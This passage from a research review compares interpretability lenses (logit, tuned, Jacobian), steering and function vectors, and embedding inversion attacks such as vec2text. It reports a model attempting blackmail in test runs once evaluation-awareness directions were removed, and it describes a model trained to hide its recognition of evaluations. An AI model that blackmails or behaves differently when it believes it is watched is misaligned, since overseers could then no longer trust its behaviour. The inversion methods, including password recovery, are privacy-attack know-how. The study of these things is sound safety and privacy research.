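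The word list also doesn't show how its words relate. The readout could contain "dog", "cat" and "chase" whichever animal is chasing the other. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the J-space contains such relations. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested the question by intervention and found no sign that models use the J-space to assign roles to concepts. Steering along the same directions did influence two of three models' statements about the roles. So a word that measurably affects the output may not take part in the computation that the output describes.

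### Three lenses on the same prompts

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew the unspoken intermediate word. They checked whether each lens placed that word among its top tokens at any layer. The tuned lens came last, and the Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two.

| Lens | Stand-in for the later layers | Finding unspoken words | Predicting the next token |
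|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Second | Second in most layers |
| Tuned lens | A map trained on the model's predictions | Worst | Best |
| Jacobian lens | Their average linear effect | Best | Worst in most layers |

One prompt from Gurnee and colleagues required the model to work out the planet Mars and then its color. The Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive depths. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before 58 percent depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent onward. Gurnee and colleagues say it tends to "skip ahead" to the output, as one would expect from its training. The tuned lens showed almost nothing on two sets where the next token at the chosen position was a period or a line break.

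They also found that in the first third of the model, the tuned lens's learned matrix is close to the identity, and removing its constant makes its predictions nearly the same as the logit lens's. So in these layers, its improvement over the logit lens comes mostly from a constant that is the same for every text.

The comparison also included interventions. On the two-step prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. Swaps along that direction also succeeded more often in three Claude models. This is stronger evidence than the word lists, but the intermediate words were all single tokens, which suits every lens that reads single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues still find the logit lens very useful in practice, since it shows much of the same content in later layers.

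A small independent comparison also favors the Jacobian lens, but it is weak evidence. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for words that the model Minerva-7B suppressed in its answers. The Jacobian lens found slightly more of them than the logit lens at every depth, including 25 against 21 in the later-middle layers. In all four cases where only one lens found the word, it was the Jacobian lens. A split this one-sided, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in eight.

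### A failed replication on GPT-2

In an attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens on two small GPT-2 models, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. The experimenters scored each lens by how highly it ranked the model's own top next token on 60 new prompts. The code seems to have been correct, since its output matched the logit lens exactly when $J_\ell$ was the identity.

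This main result conflicts less with the original work than it seems to, because Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. They consider this a benefit, since a lens meant to find intermediate words shouldn't list the final answer. Next-token prediction is therefore a poor test of their main claim. For example, it would penalize the lens for showing "spider" before the model writes "8".

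A second test in the replication, which is harder to dismiss, measured how well the lenses predicted tokens further ahead. The Jacobian lens's average over later positions might be expected to help with this, but in the smaller model the lens gave those tokens thousands of times less probability than the logit lens did. However, this test also scored the exact words that followed and didn't check for unspoken concepts.

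The experimenters first fitted the lens on 30 texts instead of the original 1,000. The smaller sample probably doesn't explain why the lens failed, because 10 texts were enough to beat both other lenses with Sonnet 4.5, and refitting on 150 texts barely changed the GPT-2 results. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text made a bigger difference, improving the average rank of the right token in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the Jacobian lens still lost everywhere.

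The choice of models is a better explanation. The two models have only 124 million and 355 million parameters, and GPT-2 suits the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues studied large commercial models and say they don't know whether smaller ones have an equally rich J-space. Another outside team reproduced several of their findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, after fitting the lens on only 25 texts. A fair test on GPT-2 would include swaps and use two-step questions that GPT-2 can answer. Until someone runs one, there is little reason to prefer the Jacobian lens on very small models.

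The replication's warning about common tokens applies to any lens. GPT-2's final normalization adds a constant that gives each token its own fixed bonus, whatever the text. These bonuses correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Without them, the median rank of the right token at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. A random ordering of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a rank of about 25,000, so the Jacobian lens's original rank of 2,759 came entirely from token frequency.

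The experimenters nearly made this mistake when they kept only the largest 1 percent of the entries in $J_\ell$. With that change, the Jacobian lens won at 7 of 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a lens that ranks them highly for every prompt gets a good average rank. Anyone who reports ranks should also print the tokens and compare them with a list of the most frequent ones.

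### What the average keeps

A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but the lens multiplies the whole hidden state by it. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked when that is reasonable. They show that if hidden states follow a normal distribution, the average Jacobian is the same matrix as the best linear fit from the hidden states to the average final state. Otherwise the two matrices can differ.

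A one-dimensional example shows how much the average slope can differ from the slope of the best-fitting line. The function $f(h) = h^3$ has slope $3h^2$. If $h$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, both the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are 3. If $h$ is always either $-1$ or $1$, the average slope is still 3, but the line through the two points has slope 1. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) question how far this account applies, because real hidden states contain large outliers and are far from normally distributed.

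Yan and colleagues measured the resulting error in Qwen3-8B and found that it grew toward the early layers, which have more layers between them and the output. This could explain why readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of a model. Gurnee and colleagues consider it equally possible that early layers contain little the model could put into words. As with the logit lens, an unreadable list from an early layer therefore doesn't show that the state is empty.

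The average is also much less even than the formula suggests. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total size. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or its close neighbors, and others involve a few positions that influence many others or are influenced by them. The lens found intermediate words better when it used only the top 10 to 20 percent of positions by size. This may be related to the effect of leaving out the first positions in GPT-2, although there the largest effects seem to have done harm.

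Ostrow and colleagues worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a vector $v$ of length one,

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect of a push along $v$. The factor $\rho_\tau(v)$ is close to 1 if the effect is similar at all later positions in a text, and $\rho_c(v)$ is close to 1 if it is similar across texts. Each factor is 0 if the effects it compares cancel out. For instance, if a push raises the score of "Paris" by 3 in half of all texts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, the average effect on that score is zero, so the lens can't show the effect, however strong it is in each text. In four open models, the directions that the lens amplified most had larger and more consistent effects than random directions.

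None of the three factors depends on how much hidden states vary along $v$. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by the lens can account for almost none or almost all of the variance, so the 6 to 7 percent figure is compatible with their theory but doesn't follow from it.

The Jacobian lens can mislead when applied to a steering vector or an optimized vector. Gradient descent can find a vector that has a strong effect on one kind of input and no consistent effect elsewhere. The lens will still rank the vocabulary, but the top words may come from weak side effects that happen to be consistent. A large steering vector can also push the model beyond the range in which the Jacobian's slopes predict its response. A readout is better evidence if the lens comes from texts similar to those the vector will be used on.

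### Concepts longer than one token

Each lens vector belongs to a single token, so the lens shows "blackmail" only as "black". A reader has to guess the rest, and the guess may come from knowing the prompt. One of two extensions developed by Gurnee and colleagues, the *template lens*, starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that end just before the word would appear. The hidden states at the end of these passages are averaged and, after some statistical corrections, become the word's vector. Swapping the vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, which swapping the vectors for the names' first tokens couldn't do.

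The template lens has some of the tuned lens's faults, including a tendency to show the answer too early. A few words also kept appearing for unrelated texts, and the researchers removed them from the list. Their other extension, the *oracle lens*, uses additional trained models to generate whole phrases whose vectors add up to the hidden state. On an email in a blackmail test, it produced "blackmail him by revealing". On average, its phrases accounted for 31 percent of the variance after rescaling so that all directions counted equally.

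*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) proposes Concept Lens, a method that takes less compute. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B needs the intermediate concept "black hole" to answer "event horizon", and the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth. Concept Lens gives the model the original prompt and likely first tokens such as "black", and has it complete them into candidate phrases. It then puts each candidate into a fixed sentence, runs the model on that sentence to get a vector, and compares the vector with the original hidden state.

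In tests on 2,400 prompts and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, Concept Lens ranked the right concept in the top ten at some layer 36.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for the template lens. The rate rose to 54.5 percent when another lens, the R-lens, supplied the first tokens. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80 to 99 percent of cases, so most failures occurred because the right concept was not among the candidates.

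The proposals depend heavily on the prompt. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly 89.9 percent of the time without using the hidden state. A fluent phrase is therefore weak evidence until the scoring step compares it with the state. Gong and colleagues also swapped the concept vectors and found that the models' answers shifted as expected. A steering vector or soft prompt has no original text to draw candidates from, so the method would need another source for them.

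### Predicting behavior from the words

If the words show what a model is about to do, they should help predict its behavior. Gurnee and colleagues looked at tests in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail someone. The readout contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognized the situation as artificial. When they removed the lens vectors for a set of such words, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 percent. This drop is partly expected, since the vectors promote saying those words. The change in behavior is more informative. After the removal, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none of 180 before.

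That experiment used words the researchers had picked from the same test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a model's behavior in individual cases. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, and to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. They fitted the Jacobian lens on the original model, which had not learned what the symbol meant, and scored hidden states by the probability the lens assigned to words about evaluation or ordinary use.

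They compared 22 ways of computing this score. They rated each one by the chance that a run with the symbol scored higher than a run without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best method, which took the score just before the model began to reason, had a median of 0.717 across four sets of prompts. It reached 0.821 on ordinary user conversations but only 0.516 on a set designed to trigger awareness of evaluation. A score based on Anthropic's word list had a median of 0.531.

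Even 0.717 is probably optimistic, because it is the best of 22 scores at the best of several positions. On one of the four sets, the prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with a score of 0.973, so the lens could do fairly well there by detecting the question's format. Other methods were no better: the best of ten linear probes reached a median of 0.661, and a model trained to answer questions about hidden states reached 0.632.

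The symbol is an imperfect label for recognition. It tracked the cues of exam-style questions much more closely than signs of a safety test, and the model learned to produce it from artificial documents. The lens might also show recognition after the model has begun to reason, or through words that are not on the lists. Donnelly and colleagues still consider their setting an easy one because the cues were conspicuous and the model did express recognition through the symbol.

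## Vectors that steer a model but cannot be read as words

A vector can reliably change a model's output even though no lens shows a sensible word for it. Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates and the model has one layer left. The unembedding matrix uses the first coordinate as the score for "hot" and the second as the score for "cold", and does not use the third. The last layer adds $s$ times the third coordinate to the first, where $s$ is $+1$ in half of all contexts and $-1$ in the rest. Let the steering vector be $v = (0, 0, 5)$.

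| | Score for "hot" | Score for "cold" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens applied to $v$ | 0 | 0 |
| Actual change when $s = +1$ | +5 | 0 |
| Actual change when $s = -1$ | −5 | 0 |
| Jacobian lens applied to $v$ | 0 | 0 |

The logit lens shows a tie because it leaves out the last layer. The Jacobian lens includes that layer, but it averages slopes of $+1$ and $-1$ and gets zero. If $s$ were always $+1$, the Jacobian lens would correctly show "hot" at 5, while the logit lens would still show a tie. When $s$ varies, no fixed list of words can correctly describe the vector, because its effect on "hot" depends on the context.

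The example is exaggerated. A real unembedding matrix has far more rows than columns, so almost every direction has some effect on the scores. A direction like the third coordinate would slightly change thousands of them, and instead of a tie, the top of the list would show whichever unrelated tokens happened to gain most.

*Steer-to-Detect* (2026) describes a somewhat similar vector, trained to help Llama-3-8B distinguish human-written from machine-written text. The same vector shifted the model's final states differently for the two kinds of text, and the tokens nearest to it did not explain the change in the output scores.

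### Function vectors

A *function vector* is a steering vector that makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without being shown examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted such vectors from *attention heads*, the parallel units that make up attention in each layer:

1. Give the model prompts with worked examples of the task, and record each head's average output at the last token.
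2. Give it prompts in which the examples have shuffled answers. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.
3. Add up the average outputs of the heads that help most across tasks. For GPT-J, the researchers used ten heads.

They added each vector to GPT-J's hidden state about a third of the way through the model, using prompts without examples. This raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, counting only questions the model could answer when given examples. They then decoded the vectors with the logit lens.

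To test whether the decoded words were enough, they also used gradient descent to build new vectors that decoded to the same tokens with the same probabilities. One version matched only the top 100 tokens, and the other matched the whole vocabulary.

| Task | Top decoded tokens | Accuracy with function vector (%) | Matching top 100 tokens (%) | Matching all tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris" | 83 | 58 | 29 |
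| Plural | "cards", "stocks", "helmets" | 47 | 23 | 27 |
| Past tense | "received", "changed", "killed" | 20 | 4 | 7 |
| Opposite | "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong" | 48 | 5 | 40 |
| Capitalization | "Vanilla", "Copy", "Adapter" | 71 | 6 | 52 |
| English to French | Fragments such as "masc" and "embr" | 45 | 5 | 42 |

For most tasks, the decoded tokens were the right kind of answer. The translation vector decoded to nonsense, although it worked about as well as the vectors for plurals and opposites. Vectors rebuilt to match the top 100 tokens had about 5 percent accuracy on four of the six tasks, so even a good list of tokens was usually not enough to rebuild a working vector.

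Matching all 50,000 or so tokens restored most of the effect for translation and opposites. The scores of a whole vocabulary nearly determine a vector's direction, so some recovery is to be expected. The unembedding matrix did register what made the translation vector work, but in small differences far down the list, where nobody would look for it. (On capitals, matching every token did worse than matching 100, but both results varied widely between runs.)

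Adding a function vector in a late layer had much less effect, which suggests that the model needs several layers to act on it. One can therefore let the model process the vector before decoding it. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) passed function vectors through the next layer and the last layer, together with some attention output from a blank prompt. The decoded words for the opposites task then included "opposite". After the vectors were trained further, the words for the plurals task included "plural" as well as possible answers.

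The Jacobian lens can also help. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) applied it to the parts of a capitals vector that came from individual heads in GPT-2. For the most readable head, the median rank was 9 for capitals that had appeared as answers in the examples and 34 for capitals outside the task's data, compared with about 21,000 for unrelated words. Other heads were less readable, so these ranks are close to a best case.

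### A larger study

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral. For each task and each of eight prompt wordings, Nadaf averaged the last token's hidden state over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over the same prompts without examples. Nadaf then added this difference to new prompts without examples, at various layers and strengths, and kept the best accuracy.

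Many of the vectors for past tenses, plurals and Spanish translation reached more than 90 percent accuracy, but their top tokens included fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". Depending on the model, an average of 0.3 to 3.5 percent of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct answers to any question in the task. Nadaf concludes that the vectors contain instructions for later layers to carry out rather than pointing toward answers.

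Yet the vectors that Todd and colleagues made for past tenses and plurals did decode to past tenses and plurals. The two studies used different models and built their vectors differently. Todd and colleagues used a few attention heads chosen for their effect on the answer, while Nadaf's difference vector includes everything that separates a prompt with examples from one without, such as length and format. Those other differences may account for some of the odd tokens.

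How a vector is built can affect how readable it is. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), a difference-of-averages vector for date-related programming decoded to "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". A vector built for the same target with the paper's own method decoded to "=datetime", "_utc" and ".strftime".

### Steering without decoding in ten cases of 72

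Nadaf also asked the stricter question of whether steering can work where the logit lens can't find the correct answer at any layer. Steering counted as working if its accuracy exceeded 10 percent. The lens counted as finding the answer if, at its best layer, it ranked the answer's first token in the top ten for more than 10 percent of examples. The comparison covered 72 combinations of task and model.

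| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens doesn't find it | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf expected the lens to succeed where steering failed, but found more cases of the opposite, 10 out of 72. Nadaf calls this pattern "universal", but only in the weaker sense that steering is at least as accurate as the lens for every task and model. The paper's detailed results contain 12 exceptions even to that claim. Six are on a task of reversing a sentence's sentiment, where the lens only has to choose between two options, and the other six are all in Mistral models.

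The counts also depend on how steering accuracy is scored. The stated rule averages it over all eight wordings, but the published counts match each vector's best wording. Applying the stated rule to the published averages gives 9 cases of steering without decoding and 8 of decoding without steering, instead of 10 and 3. This recount puts steering at a disadvantage, because the lens's scores also seem to come from its best wording. In addition, three of the 8 cases are the sentiment task, where random guessing would pass the lens's threshold. Still, a lopsided result that depends so much on the scoring isn't strong evidence of a general pattern.

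A more serious problem is that Nadaf measured steering accuracy with the vector in place but applied the lens to runs without it. The paper presents capitals in the base version of Llama as the clearest case. With the best wording, adding a vector at layer 4 produced the right capital 88 percent of the time, while the lens had it in the top ten for at most 5.6 percent of examples. But without the vector, the model gave the right capital only 8 percent of the time. At the last layer, the lens shows the model's own prediction, so its low score there mostly reflects that the unsteered model usually didn't name the capital, and provides little evidence about whether the vector's effect is readable.

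In a follow-up, Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs. In one of the ten cases, the colors of objects in the instruction-following version of Mistral, steering raised the lens's score from about 1 to 92 percent, so the answer was readable once the vector was in place. For capitals in Llama, the score stayed below 8 percent at every later layer. That is hard to reconcile with 88 percent accuracy, since at the last layer the lens should show the token that the model is about to write.

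Different scoring rules may explain the contradiction. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens counted as correct only if it produced one particular token immediately. The steering rule was even looser for the task of naming a word's first letter. As described, it would count any output of up to three tokens that contained the letter, including a repetition of the word itself. This task accounts for three of the ten cases and for the largest gap in the study, 96 against 5 percent.

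Nadaf tried two stronger decoders on the unsteered states. The first was a tuned lens with *diagonal* maps, which can rescale each coordinate and add a constant but, unlike the full version, can't move information between coordinates. It closed only one of 14 gaps. (Nadaf doesn't explain why this part of the study counts 14 cases instead of ten.) Because the maps can't mix coordinates, this result doesn't rule out a mismatch of coordinates between layers.

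The second decoder was a nonlinear probe, which can combine coordinates in ways that no lens can. If the state in the opening example had a fourth coordinate containing $s$, such a probe could multiply it by the third to compute the change in "hot". Nadaf's probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. In the best of these, it ranked the first letter in its top ten 91 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for a control probe trained on shuffled answers.

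The five failures are less informative than they look. Three are on object colors, a task with about eight possible answers, and the probe had ten guesses. The control probe scored at least as well as the real one, so the test couldn't have detected color information even if it were there. The probe also sometimes did much worse than the lens. For capitals in the base version of Gemma, the lens succeeded 93 percent of the time and the probe never did. Each probe was trained on fewer than 80 different inputs, and most of the capitals in its test probably had not appeared as answers in training.

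The incoherent token lists are the more solid result, because Nadaf decoded the vectors themselves and measured what those same vectors did.

### Reading a concept and writing it

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) show that the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction that produces it. Suppose that four words have these rows in the unembedding matrix:

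| Word | Row | After adding (1, 0) | After adding (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "king" | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| "queen" | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| "roi" (French for "king") | (2, 1) | +2 | 0 |
| "reine" (French for "queen") | (3, 1) | +3 | +1 |

Going from the male to the female word adds $(1, 0)$ in both languages. This is the *reading direction* for gender. Its dot product with the final hidden state is the score of "queen" minus that of "king", and also the score of "reine" minus that of "roi". But adding this vector to the state favors the French words, as the third column shows. Changing gender without changing the language requires adding $(1, -2)$, the *writing direction*, which raises the scores of both female words by 1 and leaves those of both male words unchanged. The cosine between the two directions is only 0.45.

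In general, the writing direction for a concept must have a positive dot product with that concept's reading direction and a dot product of zero with the reading direction of every concept that can vary independently of it. Under some assumptions, including that such concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary, Park and colleagues derive a shortcut:

$$\text{writing direction} \propto \text{Cov}(W_U)^{-1} \times \text{reading direction}$$

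Here $\text{Cov}(W_U)$, the covariance matrix of the rows of $W_U$, describes how their coordinates vary together. For the four words above, the formula gives $(4, -8)$, which points in the same direction as $(1, -2)$.

So a steering vector can write a concept well and still have a modest cosine with the direction used to read it. This alone doesn't make the vector unreadable. At the final layer, for example, the logit lens would correctly rank "queen" and "reine" highest for $(1, -2)$. But the theory covers only the final state, which $W_U$ multiplies directly. When a vector is added at an earlier layer, the later layers also transform it, as in the three-coordinate example, and the two directions can be further apart.

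Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar split inside Gemma 2. They studied *features*, the learned directions that a sparse autoencoder adds up to reconstruct a hidden state. They decoded each feature with the logit lens, then tested whether its top 20 tokens were the ones that activate the feature in text, and whether amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to write them.

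Features rarely both detected and produced the tokens they decoded to. Those in the first half of the model mostly detected their tokens, while those in the last third mostly produced them. Features in between scored low on both. One feature at layer 8 decoded to a coherent list of tokens such as "PRIMARY" and "Primary". Amplifying it had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model wrote "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a layer 22 feature that decoded to "hair" made the model write about hair.

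A coherent readout can thus accurately describe what a direction detects but misdescribe what it makes the model write. When Arad and colleagues kept only features that strongly promoted their own tokens, the average steering score on a standard test rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the features most correlated with a behavior are not the best for producing it.

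### Hundreds of directions with one effect

A single behavior can have many steering directions. Nadaf cites an experiment in which Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found more than 800 nearly orthogonal steering vectors with the same effect. They started with a vector that made a small chat model answer in computer code. They then used gradient descent to find more vectors, one at a time, that changed a later layer in the same way, keeping each new vector at right angles to all earlier ones.

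One possible explanation is that all the vectors share a small component along one effective direction. The vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at right angles, yet both move the first coordinate by 1. With many vectors, the shared part has to be tiny. The squared cosines between any one direction and a set of vectors at right angles to each other add up to at most 1, so if 800 vectors share the direction equally, each has a cosine of at most

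$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{800}} \approx 0.035$$

Such a vector needs to be long for its small useful part to have any effect. The later vectors were indeed much longer than the original, and they stopped working when the researchers shortened them to the original's length. Alternatively, the layers in between may turn quite different inputs into similar results. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may contribute.

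On the first explanation, nearly all of each vector is unrelated to writing code, and its top tokens would mostly describe that unrelated part. On either explanation, the vectors' token lists could differ completely, as they did for the input vectors that Kuratov and colleagues trained for the same passage. Nadaf's results also suggest that a vector's direction is a poor guide to its effect on the model. After accounting for the task, the cosine between vectors from two prompt wordings explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in how well the vector from one wording worked on the other.

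### What an incoherent list allows one to say

If a lens returns an incoherent list for a vector, the vector probably doesn't push strongly and directly toward a recognizable group of words, at least at that layer and through that lens. Another lens may decode it better, as some function vectors show. An incoherent list isn't a good reason to discard the vector as broken, since many of Nadaf's vectors with such lists worked more than 90 percent of the time.

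An incoherent list of decoded words doesn't show that the vector contains an instruction, because a random vector usually gives one too. Nadaf's interpretation is plausible for vectors that perform a task on new inputs, but the evidence for it is that performance and the fact that the vectors work best well before the last layer.

An incoherent list is a stronger sign of failure for some vectors than for others, depending on what they are for. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that a measure based on the logit lens predicted which concepts could be steered, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models, and which layer to steer, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.92. The paper's explanation is that the steering direction must give a high score to a target token. If a vector is supposed to promote one particular word, that word's absence from the list is a reason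 to expect failure. But a vector for translating into French has to promote a different word for each input, so the absence of any single word is not evidence against it.

When testing an unreadable vector on the model itself, it is important to look at each context separately before averaging, because increases and decreases can cancel out. In the opening example, the vector moves the score for "hot" by 5 every time, but the average change is zero.

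## Recovering text from sentence embeddings

Embedding inversion tries to recover the text that a sentence embedding was computed from. Soft prompts and most steering vectors have no such original text. Most of the research is about privacy, because companies often send only the embeddings of their documents to an outside search service and assume the service can't read the documents.

Inversion can also help people understand a search system. *Interpreting Conversational Dense Retrieval by Rewriting-Enhanced Inversion of Session Embedding* (2024) studies a system that represents a whole conversation as one vector, and uses vec2text, the best-known inversion method, to show in words what that vector contains.

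### How vec2text works

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced vec2text and treated inversion as a search. If $\phi$ is the embedding model and $e$ is the vector, the goal is to find the text whose own embedding has the highest cosine similarity with $e$:

$$\hat x = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

There are far too many texts to try them all, so two trained language models propose candidates:

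1. The *inverter* converts $e$ into 16 vectors in the format of token embeddings and generates a first guess from them.
2. The embedding model computes the embedding of the guess, $\hat e$.
3. The *corrector* receives $e$, $\hat e$, the difference $e - \hat e$ and the words of the guess, and generates a new guess.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to 50 times in the main experiments.

Vec2text can also follow several guesses at once, a technique called beam search. For each of $b$ guesses, the corrector proposes $b$ revisions. Of all these revisions, the $b$ whose embeddings are closest to $e$ go on to the next round.

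Morris and colleagues trained both models on pairs of texts and embeddings, which they made by embedding 5 million Wikipedia passages. The inverter learned to reproduce each passage from its embedding, and the corrector learned to turn the inverter's guesses into the original passages. This required the ability to embed texts of their choice, but not access to the embedding model's weights.

Vec2text needs to embed each guess to work well. After 50 rounds without beam search, it recovered 52 percent of 32-token texts exactly, while a version whose corrector was not given $\hat e$, the embedding of the current guess, recovered 4 percent. The starting guess made little difference, since after 20 rounds vec2text recovered 50 percent when it started from random tokens and 52 percent when it started from the inverter's guess.

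Inversion is more trustworthy than nearest-token decoding because it checks its result against the model. Vec2text runs the whole candidate text through the model that produced the vector and compares the two embeddings, while nearest-token decoding never runs the model on its result. Researchers can also measure Vec2text's error rate by inverting embeddings of texts they already know. They can't measure the error of a trained soft-prompt translator (covered in the next section) this way on a newly optimized prompt, because the prompt has no original text.

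### The original results and the reproduction

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main experiments with the inverters that Morris and colleagues released. The table shows the percentage of texts that each team recovered exactly, using 50 rounds and beam search. GTR-base is an open embedding model, and ada-002 is an older commercial one from OpenAI.

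| Embedding model | Text length (tokens) | Original (%) | Reproduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| ada-002 | About 32 | 60.9 | 4.8 |
| ada-002 | About 81 | 8.0 | 8.1 |

The reproduction confirmed the headline result of 92 percent exact recovery and the much lower rate for longer texts. Without beam search, it got 59 percent for GTR-base, while the original paper gives 41 percent in one place and 52 in another. Exact recovery is a strict standard, though. Even at 81 tokens, the reconstructions shared most of their words with the originals, scoring 84 out of 100 for overlap.

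The two teams used different inverters, so the drop from 60.9 to 4.8 percent doesn't refute the original figure. Morris and colleagues had trained one specifically for texts of up to 32 tokens but never released it, so Seputis and colleagues had to use the one for up to 128 tokens. They don't know why it did so badly on short texts. Nearly all its reconstructions of those texts contained errors, but their average cosine similarity with the originals was still 0.92, so someone who downloads an inverter might not notice such errors.

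The results on unfamiliar kinds of text were less stable. The researchers measured them with BLEU, which scores matching runs of words from 0 to 100. On short questions from the website Quora, the original scored 95.5 and the reproduction 95.1. On biomedical texts, the score fell from 22.8 to 8.6 in the reproduction, while on claims about climate change it rose from 44.9 to 54.8. Based on the original logs, Seputis and colleagues suspect that the first team used several versions of the inverter, some trained for longer, and sometimes tested as few as 90 texts. Published scores for one domain are therefore a poor guide to how well a particular inverter will do in another.

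### Commercial embedding models in 2026

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained new inverters and correctors for GTR-base and two current commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They tested 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives exact matches, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

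| Kind of text | text-embedding-3-small (%) | mistral-embed (%) | GTR-base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

These numbers don't show that embeddings have become safer since 2023. The share of texts recovered from GTR-base fell from 92 percent then to 9 percent on Wikipedia passages, but the model is the same, so the drop must come from the method. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and used no beam search. They also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, and the reproduction suggests that such an inverter may do badly on short texts. An attacker who used more rounds and beam search could probably recover more.

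It is harder to tell how much of each reconstruction comes from the vector. Given the topic, a language model can often fill in the rest of a sentence, especially in questions that follow a pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they didn't test how much this contributes, for instance by giving the inverter the embedding of a different text. Guessing alone could hardly produce 47 percent exact matches. But they also report a score for similarity in meaning, above 87 out of 100 for all kinds of ordinary prose, and without such a control nobody knows how high a plausible guess on the right topic would score.

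Passwords are a better test, because a language model can't easily guess them. Seputis and colleagues embedded leaked passwords with ada-002 and recovered exactly 36 percent of the easy ones, 22 percent of the medium ones (such as "Tribon1399") and 4 percent of the hard ones. Most of the information needed to recover strings like "Tribon1399" must have come from the vectors. With GTR-base, the inverter recovered none of the passwords, even though it did better on 32-token prose than it did with ada-002.

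### Inversion without a separate inverter for each model

Vec2text needs millions of training pairs for every new embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces ZSinvert, a method that avoids this. An ordinary language model writes a text one token at a time, starting from the prompt "tell me a story". At each step it proposes 30 likely next tokens for each of 30 partial texts, and the search keeps the 30 results whose embeddings are most similar to the target vector. The language model then writes sentences similar to the best result, and the search selects among them in the same way. Finally, a correction model combines several attempts into one text. This correction model was trained on attempts to invert a single embedding model, but it also helped with three others.

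The reconstructions are less accurate than vec2text's, with word overlap of 50 to 60 out of 100 on web passages. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker doesn't need the exact text, and report "leakage" of 82 to 92 percent on emails from the energy company Enron.

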